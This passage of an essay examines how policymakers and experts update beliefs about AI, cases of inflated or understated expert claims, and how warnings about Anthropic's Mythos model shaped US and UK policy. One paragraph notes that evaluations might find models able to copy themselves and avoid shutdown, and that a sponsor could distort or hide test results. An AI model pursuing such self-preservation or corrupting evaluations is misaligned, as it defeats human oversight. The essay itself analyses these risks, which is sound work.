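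In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville tested the second ability on 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. The rest were researchers and "policy practitioners", mainly the banks' own operational staff. Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these, so the participants are more like the adviser in the example than like a legislator.

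Participants first estimated how much a programme, such as free school meals, would raise school enrolment, and how likely they thought various other results were. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for combining an existing belief with new evidence. In a simple case the rule is:

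new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Variance is a measure of uncertainty, so the rule gives an uncertain study less weight. Suppose an official expects school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4 points. If the study is as uncertain as the official's own belief, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is three times that of the official's belief, *k* is one quarter and the new estimate should be 2.5.

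Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies. They also changed their estimates more when a result was above their expectations than when it was equally far below them. Together, these biases could lead people to expect a programme to work almost 10 percent better than the rule implies. Participants were also too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31 percent narrower than it should have been.

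The biases of policymakers, practitioners and researchers did not differ significantly. The study included only about 84 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but the result gives no reason to think that training in research prevents these mistakes. However, policymakers initially expected the programmes to have larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain of it, despite being less familiar with them.

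An adviser who made the first mistake might give a test of an AI model on 20 tasks almost as much weight as a test on 2,000. A letter writer could then persuade the adviser without inventing anything, by citing the few striking results that usually turn up among many small tests. Participants made this mistake less when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true effect), so how a letter presents a result may also matter.

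The effect of the bias towards good news is less clear. A powerful new model is good news to an official who hopes for economic growth and bad news to one who worries about hacking. So the experiment can't show whether officials are more likely to overrate AI or to underrate it.

### AI experts who argued for months

The largest attempt to get experts to persuade one another about AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it lasted four months in 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, who had no special knowledge of these subjects but had a record of accurately predicting near-term events. Participants made forecasts, explained them and discussed them in four stages, and the organisers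 paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risks of AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives their median estimates. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' estimate was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was 2.1 percent.

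The discussion did little to reduce such differences. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for a response and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

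The institute's next project dealt with some of these complaints. In spring 2023 it brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls about AI alone. It chose people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 concerned participants were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

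| Group | Hours spent | Estimate at the start | Estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11 people) | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned (11 people) | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Almost all of the movement was on the concerned side, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says he sees no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have brought them to agree.

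By comparison, nine minutes with a chatbot moved people in the large UK experiments by an average of 9.4 points. That number measures agreement with a political statement, while the other measures a probability, so they are on different scales. The participants were also very different, since few members of the public had spent years thinking about the issues and they had not been chosen for disagreeing with the chatbot. Still, it would be surprising if a single letter to one of these 22 people achieved what eight weeks of discussion with well-informed opponents did not.

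The result may depend on the question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. People can check a claim about what a model can do today much sooner than a forecast for 2100, so experts should change their minds about it more readily. This helps a sponsor only until someone checks the claim.

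The 22 participants also said what would change their minds. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but would take a demonstration seriously. For both groups, some of the strongest evidence would be a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1 percent, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. A sponsor who wanted to alarm these sceptics would do better to distort a test result, or mislead the people who run the test, than to write an eloquent letter. A sponsor who wanted to reassure the concerned group would have a similar reason to hide a test result.

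Like Zelizer's legislators, these experts took account of what their colleagues thought, so someone who is hardly swayed by a stranger's letter might still be persuaded by a colleague who believed it.

Resistance to persuasion is also useful only to people who are already right. The superforecasters in the tournament hardly moved towards the experts' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI's progress over the following years even more than the experts did.

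### AI researchers who were new to the question

Most AI researchers have thought less about these risks than the people in the two debates. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because people who worry choose to learn about it.

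Interviews by the researcher Vael Gates provide some evidence that learning plays a part. In early 2022 Gates presented the main arguments about dangerous AI to 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked 58 of them whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 said yes. Five to six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent reported that it had led them to do something new at work.

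These figures are much higher than the debates would suggest, but they are also less reliable. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, there was no control group, and a "lasting effect" could be a slight one. People who enjoyed the conversation might also have overstated its influence. Even so, Gates had the impression that people who had never thought about when advanced AI might arrive were more willing to revise their estimates. Experts may be hard to persuade on questions they have already argued about but much easier to persuade on new ones. New claims about AI capabilities appear every month, so even specialists often encounter unfamiliar ones.

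In a later pilot study, Gates and a colleague had 28 AI researchers rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred those written by and for machine learning researchers, and liked technical writing better than philosophical writing. The ratings measured how much they liked a text, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it changed their minds. Their favourite, a series of blog posts, hardly mentioned catastrophe, and may have been popular partly because it said little that anyone would dispute. A language model can imitate the style these researchers preferred, but that will not be enough if they liked the texts because they respected the writers.

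Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, is the one clear case here of generated text convincing a technical insider about AI. His case is enough to refute the claim that technical experience makes people immune. But how common such conversions are, and therefore how alarming, depends on how many of his colleagues talked with LaMDA at similar length and remained unconvinced. It is also unclear how much the text changed his mind and how much he was swayed by what he already believed about minds and machines. And no test result could have corrected his belief that LaMDA had feelings, though tests can correct most beliefs about what a model can do.

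### Chatbots as advisers to officials

Some officials now consult a language model when they need an answer. Bobic and Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, describe Senator Angus King using his phone during a hearing in April to ask Claude about wind and solar capacity. He then pressed the energy secretary on the cancellation of renewable energy projects. King told Bobic and Larreal that he uses Claude "all the time" and finds it very useful for data, but that one has to be careful with its analysis.

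A chatbot in this role is more like Zelizer than the stranger who wrote to the adviser. The official asks for the information, expects it to be neutral and may act on it within minutes. Zelizer's briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by more than 60 percent, which suggests how much influence a source in that position can have. The comparison is loose, because legislators met Zelizer in person and knew which caucus the briefing came from. Many officials may also trust a chatbot less than they trust their own staff.

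King's rule makes some sense because a figure is usually easier to check than an interpretation, but there is hardly time to check either during a hearing. The models in the UK experiments also persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, so a reader who distrusts only the analysis is still exposed to most of what makes the models persuasive. For example, if a senator asks how good AI models are at hacking, a chatbot could give a model's score on an easy test or a hard one. Both scores would be correct, but they might give the senator opposite impressions.

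## Are expert claims about AI inflated?

Experts have overrated AI on some subjects and underrated it on others. In 2025, MIT disowned one striking paper about AI and took down another. That July, AI reached a standard in mathematics that skilled forecasters had given it almost no chance of reaching so soon.

A claim that went beyond the evidence at the time can still come true by luck, and a careful claim can turn out to be wrong, so the outcome doesn't show whether the claim was inflated.

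### Three questions to ask about a claim

An official without technical training can catch many inflated claims by asking exactly what the claim is, what was measured, and whether the measurement supports the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed this test in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief for the Stanford institute mentioned earlier.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Even experts with PhDs get only 65 percent of them right. If a new model got a high score, that would support its developer's claim that the model is good at difficult multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The developer would need more evidence to claim that the model could answer graduate-level questions in any specialised science, because GPQA leaves out subjects such as medicine and engineering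 and has no open-ended questions. Salaudeen and colleagues think the score would give very little support to a claim that the model reasons like a graduate. They would want to see, for example, that models with high scores also do well on logic puzzles and real graduate exams.

The brief is mostly about companies that overstate what their models can do, but the same questions apply to claims that AI can't do something. If a model fails 20 tasks after a one-line instruction, the result applies only to that model with that instruction. A newer model, or the same model with a better instruction, might succeed.

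The brief also contains an example of an unsupported claim that came true. In September 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from AI's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that it could reason about mathematics like a human expert, which they thought also required common sense and adaptability. They were right that a contest for school pupils doesn't test everything a mathematician does. But by late 2026 AI was solving famous research problems, so the hasty conclusion would have looked wrong for only about a year.

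Officials therefore need to judge both the evidence for an expert's claim and whether the claim turns out to be right. One correct prediction may be luck, but someone who is repeatedly right before there is formal evidence probably knows something that isn't yet in that evidence.

### Four in five ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors were at MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

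The paper did not measure how many attacks used AI. It covered 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to groups that it said used AI. That total matches the number of attacks by the eight groups in one of its tables, from LockBit with 815 to Funksec with 74. This method would have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-driven even if the group had used AI only once, to improve an email.

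Some of the evidence that the groups used AI was also poor. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". This is a prediction about the year after the period the paper covers. Siegel and colleagues also give WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but these were computer worms from 2017 that spread largely through a flaw in Windows and did not use AI.

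Security researchers ridiculed the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, called its findings "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan then replaced the paper on its website with a note saying the paper was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more, that people should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare for it now. But if nobody had yet found a way to measure this, there was no basis for giving a figure to two decimal places.

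No official is known to have repeated the 80 percent figure, although it could have come up in a briefing or hearing without attracting attention. MIT CAMS, the research group behind the paper, did feature it in a newsletter. Around the same time, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) gave a much lower number, citing IBM, and said that one in six of that year's data breaches involved attacks driven by AI. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because many data breaches don't involve ransomware. The committee's word "driven" is also vague. It could mean that AI ran the attack or that it helped with a minor task, such as correcting the spelling in an email.

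The paper had no good evidence for its claim that criminals used AI in four out of five ransomware attacks in 2024. Criminals may well reach that share later, but that wouldn't justify the claim about 2024.

### A study that would have passed the test

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists. The scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials than colleagues who were still waiting for it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the paper and that two of MIT's leading economists praised it.

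In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not explain what was wrong with the data because student privacy laws and university policy kept the outcome of its review confidential.

By then officials had cited the paper at least twice. The Congressional Research Service, which provides research to the US Congress, described it in a briefing on 27 March 2025, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. The briefing presented the 44 percent figure as a finding and did not warn that the paper was unpublished. Five days later Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper in a speech, *The transformative power of AI*. She did not mention the 44 percent figure, but used the paper as one of three studies suggesting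 that AI helps the best performers most when the work is complex.

The claim had reached the fourth of the six steps, official advice and public statements, about four months after the paper appeared. There is no sign that anyone used targeted persuasion to get it there.

The three questions would not have helped these officials. The paper claimed that a tool had increased discoveries, and it described a sensible way to test this, which was to count discoveries at a company that introduced the tool to some scientists before others. The three questions cannot be used to check whether anybody took the measurements as described. That requires examining the data.

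The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had already reported their concerns to MIT. The university conducted its review in early February, some weeks before the congressional briefing and Lagarde's speech. Because the review was confidential, outsiders kept citing the paper until MIT published its statement on 16 May.

The Congressional Research Service issued a corrected briefing with the same date, which dropped the study and quoted MIT's warning. The original had cited two studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, along with the dropped study, in which it helped the best scientists most. The correction therefore left only evidence that less experienced workers benefit most. The text of Lagarde's speech on the bank's website still cites the paper, though her point about high performers also rests on studies of business owners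 and investors.

The paper's general claim that AI can speed up discovery has since become much easier to believe, at least in mathematics, but that is not a reason to trust its data.

### Programmers who felt faster

Much of what experts tell officials about AI comes from using it themselves. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested how reliable such impressions are. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The table shows what the results would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

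| Forecast or result | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less time | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less time | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less time | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less time | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more time | 143 minutes |

The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Even so, after months of working with and without AI, the programmers on average thought it had sped them up.

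AI skeptics could also overstate this trial's findings. It involved 16 programmers working on code they already knew well, with tools from early 2025. It does not show that AI slows programmers in general, and its result soon went out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18 percent for the ten programmers from the original trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new participants. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the plausible range is 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning group, and 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one.

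METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

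METR (2026) also ran a survey, which suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including programmers and academics, how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be true of the same person, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not matter much to the project.

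Even the lower figures may be unreliable. The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's original trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the trial involved different people and measured time rather than value. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

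In early 2025, the claim that AI made experienced programmers much faster was inflated. Citing METR's original trial in late 2026 as proof that AI doesn't help programmers also overstates the evidence, and today's models are far better than any that METR tested.

### Forecasts that were too low

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament described earlier gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

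The outcome was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters', so it is some evidence that the experts understood AI better. But one surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, because events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in every 43 cases.

Progress in research mathematics was even more surprising. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. The record before that was four in a year, so even a forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have predicted only two in those six months.

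OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That is an extraordinary achievement, but someone who saw only the list of successes might greatly overestimate how likely the model is to make progress on the next problem.

AI's progress in mathematics has also changed some people's forecasts about AI in general. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the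 change.

Patel's new forecast covers much more than mathematics, so the third question applies. A computer can often check a proof quickly, which makes it easier to train a model to write proofs and to throw out the bad ones. Finding out whether a drug works takes much longer. The evidence for AI research is more direct. METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Patel's forecast is therefore better supported for AI research than as a claim about every field.

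The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two were not forecasting exactly the same thing, so they may disagree less than the dates suggest. It will be years before anyone can tell whose forecast was more accurate.

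### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a harder case, because some parts of the claim had much better support than others. Anthropic said it restricted the model because its hacking ability was a leap beyond earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. A cynic could call this good advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very impressive.

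Hacking involves several skills, including finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. These skills don't always go together. A programmer may find many flaws that nobody knows how to exploit, and an attacker can exploit a flaw that somebody else found and published.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model. It concluded that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but that it was unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding them. Anthropic's claim of a leap was therefore well supported for exploitation, but an official who applied it to all hacking would have gone beyond the evidence.

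The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs tests closer to a whole attack by building simulated company networks and asking models to break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small test network. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. But the network was weakly defended, so the result does not show that the model would get into a well-protected company.

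Eight months later, other models had gone much further. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because nobody was actively defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The results do not confirm everything people believed about Mythos Preview in April, because they concern different models. But an official who had dismissed Anthropic's warning as marketing would have had little time to prepare for these later models.

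In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On its own, the release could mean either that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had suggested or that the company had found a way to control it.

Anthropic's technical report on Mythos also included a productivity survey, which was weaker evidence. METR describes it as a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys overestimate the benefit because they count time saved on tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. An official could reasonably accept what Anthropic said about exploiting software flaws and still be sceptical of its productivity figures.

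### Who gains from exaggerating or playing down

None of these errors is known to result from targeted persuasion. Ordinary motives could explain many of them, and those motives depend on where an expert works.

Cybersecurity companies sell more when their customers are worried. The ransomware paper deserves extra scrutiny because two of its authors were from such a company and it recommended that executives adopt AI-enabled security. Academics benefit from surprising results. The paper on materials scientists reached Congress and the European Central Bank within months, which probably would not have happened if it had reported that the AI tool made no difference.

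AI developers may want to stress one ability and play down another. Anthropic stressed Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but METR doubted the company's claim that its models were still below the early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

Independent evaluators face such pressures too. In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had learned to distrust their impressions, but it also considers that they may have overcorrected. METR became well known for finding that AI slowed programmers down, so it might be late to notice when that stops being true.

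Officials have their own motives. In her speech, Lagarde argued that the risks of underestimating AI and falling behind again were too great for Europe to ignore, and an official who believes this may be less inclined to question an encouraging study.

The subject matters as much as the employer, because some claims are much easier to check than others. According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after posting them, because of a sign error. The ransomware figure lasted for months, partly because criminals don't publish their methods. Claims about productivity fall in between, because randomised trials can test them, but METR's experience suggests such trials get harder to run as people become less willing to work without AI. Forecasts of superintelligence are the hardest to check.

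### Is there a general tendency to exaggerate?

These cases don't show how often experts exaggerate. They are well known because someone made an embarrassing mistake or because AI made astonishing progress, and claims that turned out to be about right attract little attention. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to collect a large sample of claims before anyone knew the outcomes and then check all of them. The forecasting tournament came closest, and its participants mostly underestimated AI progress. But forecasters have different incentives from a company describing its own product.

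The record shows that experts sometimes exaggerate and sometimes understate, and that their errors differ between fields. The claim that experts generally exaggerate AI therefore needs its own evidence.

A blanket discount would also be a poor remedy. If an official halved every number experts gave, their 8.6 percent chance of an Olympiad gold medal would become 4.3 percent, which is further from what happened. The 80 percent figure for ransomware attacks would become 40 percent, which has no better evidence behind it.

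## Do expert claims move AI policy and misdirect security measures?

Research can change what governments do, and in 2026 one company's warning about its own AI model changed American and British policy within weeks. It is much harder to say what those governments would have done without the warning, or whether they then protected the right things. Nobody has linked AI-generated text to any of the decisions below. The decisions are relevant to the last two of the six steps, in which a decision changes and the change makes it worse.

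### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Officials often cite experts, but this is weak evidence of influence, because an official may choose a policy first and then look for an expert who supports it. Hjort and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which politicians to invite to hear research findings. In 2016, 1,818 Brazilian mayors attended a convention for recently elected municipal leaders. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. A presenter described trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which simple reminders raised compliance by 10 percent.

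About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminder letters. In the control group, 32 percent were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. On these figures, about 334 mayors attended and about 33 municipalities adopted the policy because their mayor did. The mayors' tax officials also changed their beliefs about the letters, so the information spread within town halls much as Zelizer's briefings spread within shared offices.

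Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, which made this a favourable test. The information also came from a municipal association that the mayors trusted and from researchers at well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. If so, the mayors were following the source more than the evidence, and the same source could have led them to adopt a useless policy.

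In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, about a quarter did not change their estimate of a programme's effect after seeing a study of it. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, the researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to good news, but they did find that officials paid too little attention to sample size. By one calculation, the larger of two studies should have had about 11 times the influence of the smaller, but it had less than twice as much. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a summary of the research, warns that people with an interest in the outcome may exploit mayors' openness to research by showing them selective evidence.

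### Why cause is hard to show in AI policy

Few people feel strongly about tax reminders, whereas AI policy decisions often face pressure from several sources at once, including some of the world's richest companies, rivalry with China, a divided governing party and a worried public.

In May 2026 the White House planned a ceremony for President Trump to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models so that it could find and fix vulnerabilities before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe how the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing and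 give China the lead. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, while another source said he "just hates regulation".

On the other side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had called for mandatory testing. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the requested period of early access was about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

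Industry lobbying, competition with China and a dislike of regulation would each have pushed the number down, so a researcher cannot tell from the result which of them did. Trump's explanation does not settle it, because a politician has reason to give the most respectable motive available. To isolate the effect of an expert's claim, a researcher would need to compare similar officials who had not heard it, as in Brazil, but everyone in Washington heard about Mythos at roughly the same time.

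### A Manhattan Project for AI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published 32 recommendations to Congress. The first, MeriTalk reported, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. This was an attempt to influence policy, but it was not yet policy because the commission can only advise.

Officials gave thin evidence for it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck". But that statement was about important new technologies in general, and the leader varied by technology. It does not show that China was racing to build general AI, or that a government project would get there sooner than American companies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company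 Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. His argument is a good reason to care who leads, but it is not evidence of how close anyone was to building general AI.

Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running its own general AI project by about 2027 or 2028. The essay attracted a lot of attention in policy circles and may have made the commission's proposal seem less strange, but the order of events does not show that the commission got the idea from it.

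Later policy matched the commission's talk of a race more closely than its proposal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's July 2025 AI plan described a race with China that the government expected to win by removing regulatory barriers for companies. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme whose founding order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research, not to build general AI. Washington would probably have talked about a race even without the commission's report, because it had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

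### How governments reacted to Mythos Preview

Mythos is better evidence that expert claims have influence, because officials named it when explaining their actions. On 7 April 2026, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted the banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos or similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting.

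The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Reporters disagreed about how much of the discussion concerned Mythos. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) says Mythos dominated the discussions, while The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the war in the Middle East did.

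British ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in a letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI was becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. They cited the UK AI Security Institute's test of the AI model Mythos, and the law firm Wiggin quotes them as calling the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than its predecessors. About a week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services and described the same test as showing a model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The two groups of executives got different impressions of the same result, without anyone inventing evidence. The institute had stressed significant limits to what its test could show about real attacks, according to The Record.

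The warning led officials in Washington to reverse the government's stated position. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, he told the heads of the biggest AI companies on a call that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Sarkari Forms reposted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that in May Hassett compared the process the government was planning to the approval of a new drug and added that "Mythos is the first". The government also signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

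Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also mentions that a public backlash against data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. That backlash gave the administration a reason to look stricter on AI regardless of what Mythos could do.

Officials might have acted even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. They had known about the model since February, according to an official cited by The Daily Beast. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar hacking abilities, after consulting the administration. By early May, the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Anthropic's announcement therefore probably brought the change forward by some months and made it more abrupt.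 This effect is smaller than the headlines suggested, but it is still important because models improve so quickly.

Officials also responded differently to the same claim, though they all took it seriously. British ministers mostly told companies to improve their defences. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but its officials were split. According to TechCentral.ie, one camp, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions to keep such models from China, while another, including Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, preferred voluntary early access.

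### The order against Fable 5

On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that used Mythos as the leading example of AI's dangers and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* relays a report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Bessent as Amazon's point of contact, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

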